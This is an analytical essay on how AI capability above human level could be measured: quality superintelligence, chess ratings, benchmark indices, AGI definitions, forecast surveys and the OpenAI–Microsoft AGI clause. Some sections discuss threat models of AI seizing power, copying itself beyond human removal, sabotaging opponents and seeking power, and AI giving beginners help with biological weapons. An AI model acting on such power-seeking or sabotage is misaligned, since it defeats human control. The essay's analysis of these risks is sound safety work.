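A machine's speed and the number of its copies are easy to measure, but it is much harder to say what would make a mind better in some other way. Besides speed and collective superintelligence, Bostrom described a third form, quality superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, summarizes it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, emphasizes intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, and adds that the system needn't be better or faster at the things humans can do. The guide compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

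Bostrom's case for this third form rests on analogies with other animals and with people who lack a particular mental capacity. Vinge's 1993 essay makes the same point with a sped-up dog. If the dog lacks something like language, extra time doesn't supply it. The analogy is good evidence that speed can't always replace quality, but weaker evidence that any mind could exceed ours in the way ours exceeds a dog's, which David Deutsch denies. The guide's phrase "in practice" makes the idea easier to defend. Even if a person with unlimited time and paper could follow any explanation, a machine that kept a thousand interacting parts in mind at once might find explanations that no person would find in a lifetime.

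According to the guide, the forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could use its extra thinking time to design a better one. The dog mind that Vinge imagines running at high speed couldn't do this, so the claim about indirect reach can only be true of minds that are already clever enough to do AI research.

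In the discussion under the guide, a reader, PhilGoetz, argued that human history suggests a large number of ordinary minds can't make up for the lack of a better one. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. A physicist replied that early researchers make the easy discoveries. For example, the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable experiment required stacking flawless sheets of graphene and boron nitride and wiring them up without a short circuit. Both explanations fit the historical record, so it doesn't settle how far more minds can substitute for better ones.

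Ngo defines superintelligence as outperforming all of humanity working together without other advanced AI. This avoids the problem by considering only results, which is sensible for anyone worried about what machines could do, but it doesn't isolate quality. Within mathematics, open problems are a rough substitute for a contest against all of humanity, though mathematicians have never dropped everything else to work on one together.

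### From par-human to optimal

Yudkowsky's terms for levels of ability describe performance in one domain at a time. The page *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* on Arbital, a wiki he helped found, illustrates most of them with board games.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Weaker than people, but with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
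| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far better, or wins in ways that shock experts | The first signs in Go in 2017 |
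| Optimal | Perfect play | Checkers programs in 2007 |

"Efficient" is the least familiar term and perhaps the most useful. For some years after chess programs overtook grandmasters, a person and a program together could still beat a program alone, so the person was contributing something. Arbital dates the end of this advantage to about 2016, though its page includes a request for a better source.

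An efficient system can still be wrong. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence might not get the exact number, but no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the machine would already have corrected for that. He compares this to the stock market, where we don't expect anyone without private information to foresee a 20% rise in Microsoft's share price.

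The grades don't always come in the same order. A Go program could be far stronger than human masters and still make some moves that a master can see are wrong. That program would be strongly superhuman but not efficient. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a little practice, and two perfect players always draw, so a perfect program is optimal but not superhuman. For this reason, Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman *or* optimal in every cognitive domain.

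How far a machine can surpass people depends partly on how much room the task leaves above human performance. Tic-tac-toe leaves no room to surpass someone who plays it perfectly. Arithmetic is just as simple in principle, but a computer can be billions of times better at it if speed counts. The limit in tic-tac-toe also holds only within the rules. Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage the other player.

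### Is human level a special point on the scale?

*My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, places the village idiot and Einstein very close together on a scale of intelligence, though in everyday life they seem to mark its two ends. A mouse and a chimpanzee are to their left, and a long empty line stretches to their right. Yudkowsky argues that the two men have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, they differ in fine tuning, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

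AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* finds that machines usually took decades to cross the human range in the skills it examines, mostly board games. Many people had forecast that AI would cross it almost before anyone noticed, because they thought the range was so narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time from beginner to superhuman at about 49 years. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, gives more than 30 years. The project's other summaries, collected in AI Impacts (2020), give over 30 years for checkers and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, though AI had reached only a high professional level in StarCraft. Progress was much faster on ImageNet, a test of recognizing what is in a photograph, where programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three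 years.

The chess figures also show that progress neither stalled nor sped up sharply when programs passed the best human. In 1957, the best program had a rating of around 800, roughly that of a beginner, though AI Impacts couldn't trace the source of that number. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902, passing the highest rating any human had achieved. By 2020, the best program had reached 3558. The top program's rating rose by about 43 points a year until 2006 and about 47 a year afterward.

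Human ability varies widely in practice, even though human brains are very alike. Scott Alexander took up this puzzle on Slate Star Codex in 2017, starting with an explanation from AI Impacts. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and some of them probably make brains work less well. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, a brain-dead person's brain may have much the same structure as a healthy one, but it doesn't follow that the gap between them is easy to cross. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* therefore argues that similar brains don't imply a narrow range of ability.

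This is a convincing reply to the argument from anatomy, but AI Impacts' measurements have limits too. Much of the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster comes from practice, so a range that starts with people who have barely played exaggerates differences in underlying ability. The number of years AI took to cross the range depends on how fast researchers and hardware were improving, as well as on how wide the range is. AI Impacts also warns that board games may be unusual.

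More recently, the best AI models went from average to expert human level on technical and scientific tests in about two and a half years, compared with decades for chess and Go. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) used such tests to place AI models and several groups of people on a common scale. The best models passed average people in December 2022, skilled people from other fields in February 2024 and experts in the subject in May 2025.

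The lab expects AI to pass top performers around October 2027 if the trend continues in a straight line. The top-performer level is based on two scores, the best player's score on a test called GeoBench and the 90% that a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist got on hard competition problems. These scores are little help in comparing AI with the best research mathematicians, whose open problems AI was already solving in September 2026.

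Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He added that the time so far was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

His diagram also shows a great deal of room above Einstein, which is a separate claim. AI Impacts' evidence hardly bears on it, because that evidence compares the human range with the space below it. AI Impacts explicitly leaves open how far intelligence could extend above. The human range could be wide compared with the gap between a mouse and a person and still be tiny compared with the range above it.

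Progress has not slowed around human level, at least on Epoch AI's index. We might have expected today's systems to slow there because language models learn largely from human writing, and imitation alone might carry them only to about human level. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length came out, compared with six a year for models without such training. The faster period includes the months in which, by the policy lab's estimate, AI passed the experts.

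### Why scores relative to people run out

IQ shows the problem most clearly, because an IQ-like score can't measure how far apart two machines are once both are smarter than everyone alive. Test-makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. About one person in 740 scores 145 or higher. At 190, it is about one in a billion, and at around 195, one in eight billion. An IQ of 250 doesn't describe anyone, because the scale is based on how many people reach each score, and too few people are alive for anyone to be expected to score that high. This is a practical reason to prefer an absolute measure, as Legg and Hutter do.

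Other human-based measures have the same limit. The top level on Google DeepMind's 2023 scale is "better than every human", which covers both a chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that could start without a rook and still win every game. METR's time horizons are based on how long skilled people take to complete tasks, so they can't be extended to tasks that no person has ever finished.

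José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have tied difficulty scales to the share of the world's population that would succeed. If a tenth as many people can do a task at each successive level, one person in a thousand can do a level 3 task and about eight people on Earth can do a level 9 task. Level 10 would correspond to less than one person. Within the human range, this scale is easy to interpret and much more informative than a raw test percentage, because it shows whether the test was hard. Above level 9, researchers have to extrapolate from what made the earlier levels harder, such as longer chains of reasoning or more specialized knowledge. That may work for a few levels, but they can't check the results against human performance.

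### Ratings from contests

A contest doesn't need a human in it. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use only who beat whom. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap | Expected score | Points lost in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.57 | 427 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 240 |
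| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 700 | 0.98 | 17 |
| 1,400 | 0.9997 | 0.3 |

The first row shows Rybka's lead in 2006 over Garry Kasparov's best rating. With that lead, Rybka, which Arbital uses as an example of a program that "always wins", had an expected score of only 57% against Kasparov at his peak. The 2020 program leads Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 by 676 points, which gives it an expected score of 98%.

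Ratings can keep rising because players don't all have to play each other. Measuring a gap of 1,400 points directly would take thousands of games, since the weaker player would hardly ever score. But if program A scores 98% against program B, and B scores 98% against the human champion, a few hundred games are enough to place A about 1,400 points above the champion. With enough programs in between, ratings have no obvious upper limit.

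Ratings depend on the opponents faced, though. Programs are rated mostly on games against other programs and people on games against people, so the 676-point gap is only as reliable as the link between the two rating lists. A program might also beat other programs by exploiting weaknesses that humans don't share. Ratings can't distinguish between players who have all reached perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, perfect players always draw with each other, whatever their abilities at other tasks.

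A more basic limitation is that a rating gap measures winning chances, not amounts of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a mathematics test. If someone's chance of outscoring you rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, those are equal steps on an Elo-like scale, but they don't mean that the person has gained one unit of mathematical ability over you and then another. A tiny, reliable advantage can produce a huge rating gap in a game where small advantages decide the result. Carlsen's heavy losses to the best program don't show whether it has twice his chess ability or a hundred times as much, or whether such a ratio means anything.

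### Scales built from many tests

Epoch's index extends the idea from players facing each other to models facing benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind. The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores at once.

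Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 5. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 5 should score 99% and 50%. The hard benchmark therefore separates the two models much more clearly. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes benchmarks as instruments that each work only within a limited range of capability. Because these ranges overlap, Epoch can compare an early model with a recent one that never took the same test.

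The calculation uses no human scores, so human level has no special place on the scale. But the scale works only while there are benchmarks that the best models still fail, and Epoch AI warns that a value means nothing in isolation, so a score of 166 is informative only next to other models' scores. Epoch intends the scale to be linear, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay on y-axes objects that the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

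METR's time horizon offers a partial check on the index's spacing. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of that horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, close to what others report. This agreement is encouraging, but the same essay points out that the two measures are not independent. Both rely on tests that people designed with current models in mind, so a shared flaw in measurement could make both appear to accelerate.

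Epoch AI also admits that a single number for capability is "over-simplified". Scores tend to rise together overall, but Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between models' results on a programming test and on a difficult test of general knowledge. The simplification works much less well when humans are put on the same scale. When the policy lab used all 38 benchmarks, its average human ranked above its experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI, while the experts had taken tests that are hard for everyone. The lab got a sensible order only after removing eight benchmarks, and most of its human groups still had just two to four scores. One remedy is to give each kind of skill its own scale, which would be more accurate but would lose the single ranking that made the index attractive.

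Hernández-Orallo's new sequence test goes further in removing people from the scale, because it can rate a question that nobody has ever answered, but it covers only a narrow range of questions. Of all these methods, it comes closest to what Legg and Hutter wanted, while Epoch's index covers far more of what people use AI for.

### Judging work that no human can check

All of these scales work only if someone can mark the answers. Marking an answer is often easy even when producing it is hard. A spectator who can't explain any of a chess program's moves can still see that it has delivered checkmate. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Forecasts can be checked by waiting to see what happens. In such tasks, a judge can mark the answers no matter how far the contestant's ability exceeds their own.

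Long mathematical proofs used to be harder to check, because they had to convince specialists, who could miss a mistake and might need years to read the whole proof. Now someone can write the theorem and proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean uses a small program to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This works however long or strange the proof is, even if no person could have found it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was checked this way.

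A person still has to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it matches the intended meaning, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. In Lean, for instance, the natural numbers start at zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube. A formal version that allowed zero would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a machine could "disprove" the theorem in one line. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so a human expert can feasibly read them carefully.

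Checking the proofs of two different theorems also doesn't show which was harder to find. Mathematicians judge that partly by how long people had tried and failed, which brings back the comparison with humans. A correct proof also may not teach anyone why the theorem is true. A mathematician who wants a method to use on the next problem may get little from 10,000 lines of valid steps.

Most work can't be specified formally. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a legal argument persuasive or a company's strategy wise, so evaluators ask people which answer they prefer. Yudkowsky's remark about the chimpanzee applies to these judges. Suppose they can recognize quality only up to level 10. Systems at levels 12 and 20 will then both look like a 10, so each will win about half the comparisons between them, and their ratings will be about the same. If one writes more charmingly, it may even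 be rated higher, regardless of the quality of its advice.

Judges can sometimes test abilities beyond their own by starting from the answer. Someone who multiplies two large primes can set a factoring problem that they could not otherwise solve, and Hernández-Orallo's test similarly builds each sequence from a known rule. It can also be easier to test a claim's consequences than to follow the reasoning behind it. Few people who heard about general relativity in 1919 could have derived it, but astronomers could photograph stars during an eclipse to check whether their light had bent by the predicted amount.

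Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency suggests another test, in which experts change the machine's work however they like and see whether the changed version does better. In Ethan Mollick's judgment, his complaints improved the literature course that Claude Fable 5.2 built for him, so by that judgment the model wasn't yet efficient at designing courses. If experts' changes stop helping, people have nothing left to add, and they can establish this without understanding the work. They still need some way to tell which version did better, and the test can't distinguish a system slightly beyond the experts from one far beyond them.

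Ability is hardest to compare on decisions whose results arrive late and only once. If a government adopts a machine's fifty-year pension plan instead of one from its own officials, it will have to wait fifty years to learn how the plan turned out. Even then it may not know whether the machine's advice was better, because it will never see how the officials' plan would have done.

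## Is human level the threshold that matters for forecasts and safety?

Human level is a poor threshold for most safety decisions. The outcomes people fear, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI that seizes power, depend on particular abilities, and AI could acquire those long before or long after it matches humans at everything. Human level works better for predicting when machines can replace people. But median forecasts of when AI will reach human level have ranged from 2030 to 2116, partly because researchers word the question differently.

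### Why a missing ability may not matter

We want to know when AI could take over AI research, put most people out of work, overpower us or help someone cause a pandemic. The objection to the human-level threshold is that none of these requires everything humans can do. Designing a virus, for example, doesn't require being good at recognizing faces or inventing recipes. Since AI's abilities are so uneven, it will probably have everything it needs for one of these outcomes while it is still worse than a child at something else.

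AI can also get a result without the abilities that humans use to get it. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse intuition than their opponents but won by calculating more moves. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that normally beats the best professionals. He slowly surrounded its stones with a large loop of his own, and the program failed to detect the threat. Before that, most players would have assumed that anyone of championship strength could see such a threat.

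An AI's failure at some human skill is reassuring only if the outcome we're worried about requires that skill. The phrase "human level" makes this easy to forget. People dismiss a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy well because it loses to the best players, or they assume the danger will begin when machines become conscious.

Evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that AI's abilities do not all reach human level together. If they did, human level would be a good stand-in for every dangerous ability, and the objection would be much weaker.

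### One danger below human level and one above it

An AI that can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon needs a specialist's knowledge of one field and the ability to answer questions. It doesn't need to be able to run a year-long project or handle laboratory equipment, because the beginner does that.

An AI could make the world far more dangerous without having human-level general ability. Suppose one person in a million would start a pandemic if they could, and one in 100,000 has the skills. If the two are unrelated, we should expect about 0.08 people with both among the world's eight billion, which probably means nobody. If AI raises the share with the skills to one in 100, we should expect 80. These numbers are invented, and the wish and the skills may well be related. A human comparison is still useful, since we would judge the AI's advice against a virologist's,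 but the AI's performance at most other human tasks is irrelevant to this risk.

Overpowering all of humanity would take far more than human-level ability. No single person, however gifted, could defeat everyone else, so an AI that only equaled a gifted person couldn't either. It would have to be far more capable or work with a great many copies of itself, and those copies as a group would be far above human level.

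This assumes that people resist. Dictators with ordinary human abilities have taken over countries because soldiers and officials obeyed them. If a government had already put AI in charge of its weapons and power grid, a fairly mediocre system might have a similar opportunity. How capable an AI must be to seize power therefore depends on how much control people have given it, and testing the AI alone won't reveal that.

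### AI research and ordinary work

Automating AI research may matter more than either example, because it could make many other abilities arrive sooner. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample is small, but it includes many of the people best placed to judge.

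An AI could automate this research and still be unable to do most human jobs. It might even make up for a weakness at research itself. For example, if it lacked an experienced scientist's sense of which ideas are promising, it could test many more ideas, provided it had enough computing power.

Experts disagree about how much faster progress would become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance. Superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, gave it 8%, or 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. In Field and colleagues' interviews, academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

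In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If they are right, AI could cross several thresholds in quick succession, since a company with superhuman AI researchers might soon have systems that match people at nearly everything. The order of the thresholds would then matter less for planning for the 2030s, though it would still matter a great deal for deciding which protections a company needs in 2027.

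Economic change also begins before human level. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. AI improved gradually at many tasks rather than suddenly mastering a few. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 it will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" between 88% and 97% of the time.

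This is good evidence that work won't change all at once when AI reaches human level. But the study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt. Employers also need someone to do the rest of the job, so the success rates don't show how many people AI could replace.

### Other thresholds

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often interpret this as economic growth becoming ten times as fast. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three. The definition focuses on what most people care about, and a collection of narrow systems could satisfy it. Its main weakness is that we can confirm that AI meets it only after the change has happened. Whether a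 system qualifies also depends on laws and customers, so one that could cure most diseases wouldn't be transformative if every government banned it.

Karnofsky came closer to describing an ability in 2021 with PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is one or more systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid arguments about AGI, and thought that something narrower would be enough to make this the most important century in history. But the definition leaves out systems that automate most of these activities, which could also matter a great deal. By Amdahl's law, an AI that instantly did 95% of the work on a research project could make it go 20 times as fast, but it wouldn't count as PASTA because people would still have to do the rest.

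In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced the concept of "prepotent AI", a system that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humans couldn't stop. Such a system wouldn't need general intelligence. It might qualify by being extremely persuasive, or by copying itself faster than people could remove it. The concept describes the worst outcomes better than any comparison with a human mind, but it is of little use as a warning. Whether people can stop a system depends partly on how well they cooperate, and nobody can safely test this by releasing the system.

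Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI describes systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also understand what they could do by gaining or keeping power over people. Unlike test scores, the definition also covers whether a capable system acts as an agent. But planning and strategic understanding come in degrees and are hard to verify from outside. The definition also excludes an AI that only answers a terrorist's questions, because Carlsmith was concerned with AI that seeks power itself.

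AI companies need thresholds they can act on, so their safety frameworks focus on particular dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tie stronger protections to specific dangerous capabilities instead of to general intelligence. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold for models that could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's policy of the same year includes one for autonomous AI research.

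These thresholds apply the objection directly, and they are more practical than the other alternatives because a company can test for them before it releases a model. Their main weakness is that they cover only dangers somebody thought to list. The companies also write their own thresholds and have an interest in deciding that a profitable model hasn't reached one.

### How wording changes a forecast

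In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. For "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The two answers seem to contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later.

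The two questions had different introductions, which may explain some of the gap. The survey asked about particular occupations before it asked about full automation, which could have reminded people how hard some jobs are to automate. Only the question about machine intelligence told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. According to the RAND review, asking in a different way can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition.

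The RAND review itself shows how easily definitions get mixed up. It explains the gap partly by saying that full automation requires machines to be in use, although AI Impacts asked only whether they *could* do the work. It also gives two definitions of high-level machine intelligence. One covers every task, while the other, from a different survey, covers most professions and is much easier to meet. Language models drafted most of the text, but RAND's researchers checked it, and human experts make the same kind of mistake.

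Both dates in the AI Impacts survey had moved closer since 2022, by 13 years for machine intelligence and 48 for full automation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys also mentions a 2024 survey, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

Other forecasters have used different definitions and reached very different dates.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
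| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| People forecasting AI progress in 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotics test | 2032 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
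| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The 2030 figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which asks about "human-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts uses the same abbreviation, HLMI, for "high-level machine intelligence". The 2030 forecast's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so it is easier to meet than one that includes physical work. The forecasters also differed from AI Impacts' respondents. Epoch AI describes them, with some oversimplification, as junior AI professionals who expect this kind of AI by 2040 and think it might have horrible consequences. We therefore can't tell how much of the 17-year difference from the AI Impacts survey comes from the wording.

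The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. A footnote in the article describes the standard as "top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile.

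The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it does. For someone who held exactly the median views, the overall chance of AGI would reach 50% only by the late 2050s, when the chance conditional on agreement before 2100 reaches 62.5% (80% × 62.5% = 50%). News reports that give the date as 2050 leave out both this condition and the very demanding definition.

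### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus users forecast two AGI milestones, each defined by a list of tests that a single system must pass. The easier milestone, "weakly general AI", requires success in a Turing test, questions about what a pronoun refers to, the mathematics section of the SAT college entrance exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of May 2027, with a quarter of the probability before the end of 2025. By October, the median was August 2027.

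The harder question is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, do well on a broad test of academic knowledge, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. In 2020, the median forecast was around 2070. In October 2025 it was October 2033, and in mid-March 2026 Longterm Wiki recorded it as September 2032.

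Lists like these let forecasters settle a question without arguing about the meaning of "general". But a developer could meet many of the requirements, other than the Turing test, one at a time with narrow methods. The RAND review suggests that this makes Metaculus dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The model car requirement could make the dates later. An AI that can do any office job and outperform every AI researcher would not count as general if it couldn't control a robot hand well enough to fit small parts together, even though it would threaten office workers' jobs just as much.

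A third Metaculus question, about human and machine parity by 2040, sets a much higher intellectual standard. A machine has to outscore at least two of three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science, on a two-hour exam designed to favor the students. Most people would fail, so the standard is closer to the level of a small academic elite than to that of a typical person.

### Disagreements that wording can't explain

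Some forecasts seem to disagree only because they predict different stages. The RAND review distinguishes when an ability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it starts to change society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories adopted electricity. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

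But the RAND review also finds that people with similar training can still disagree widely when using the same data and definition. A precise question doesn't guarantee a good forecast, either. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI no more than about a 30% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but OpenAI's proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, came the following year.

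In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Naam estimates, based on other tests, that the best models were already at 26.7 hours in September. Unless that estimate is too high by more than a factor of three, AI reached eight hours earlier than either group expected.

These misses are part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This is a good reason to suspect the 2050 median is too late. It is weaker evidence for any particular earlier date, because outperforming a top professional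 in *every* office occupation is a much stricter requirement than doing well on software tasks.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

For several years, billions of dollars depended on when OpenAI would reach AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to it. Their contract became public during the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

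That definition leaves open who decides whether AGI has been reached. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, which might have let it end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In 2023, the companies reportedly also agreed on a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a news report that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

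Profits are easier to verify than a claim that AI outperforms people at most valuable work, but profit is a strange measure of intelligence. A narrow system could pass a profit test if its market were enormous, and a very general one might fail if competitors gave away something just as good.

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft in October 2025, which required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even for models developed after AGI. But Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights when AGI arrived, and OpenAI could stop sharing revenue once the panel had verified it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that verification or in 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contract's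 definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

Two months later, the companies replaced most of this with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that its license would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030. These payments would be capped in total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI published the same terms.

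Neither company mentioned AGI in listing the new terms, so Willison had to infer that the clause was no longer in force. The inference is sound for the revenue payments, which no longer depend on technology, and for exclusivity, which Microsoft has already given up. The published terms don't mention access to research methods, so the panel may still have a role there. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), supports Willison's broader conclusion. It reports that at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman told journalists that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

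The companies had good reason to prefer fixed dates. If the old terms had still applied in September, Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" could have started a legal dispute over OpenAI's revenue.

A narrower milestone would not necessarily have solved the problem. The Decoder notes that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, while the contract still depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" at that point, which would make it easy to claim they had met the goal.

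### Reasons to keep the term

Most people immediately understand "AI that can do whatever a person can", whereas Carlsmith's three properties take a paragraph to explain, and few legislators will remember them. But people agree less about what human-level AI means than it seems. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. "AGI" is good enough for starting a conversation about advanced AI, but too vague to use in a law without a definition.

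Keeping the question the same also allows comparisons over time. Nilsson's employment test and AI Impacts' surveys are both about machines that can do human work, while nobody in 1990 made forecasts about an "automated coder". An analysis of a small sample of older predictions found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. Nobody could have noticed this pattern if each generation had predicted a different milestone. The more recent shift toward earlier dates is informative because the question has stayed the same.

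Human level can also serve as a backstop for safety frameworks. An AI that can do everything people can do has every dangerous ability that any person has, including ones that no company thought to list. So reaching human level would be a good reason for strong protections even if the system had passed every specific test. But an AI below human level could still be dangerous, so falling short of that level wouldn't be a good reason for weaker protections.

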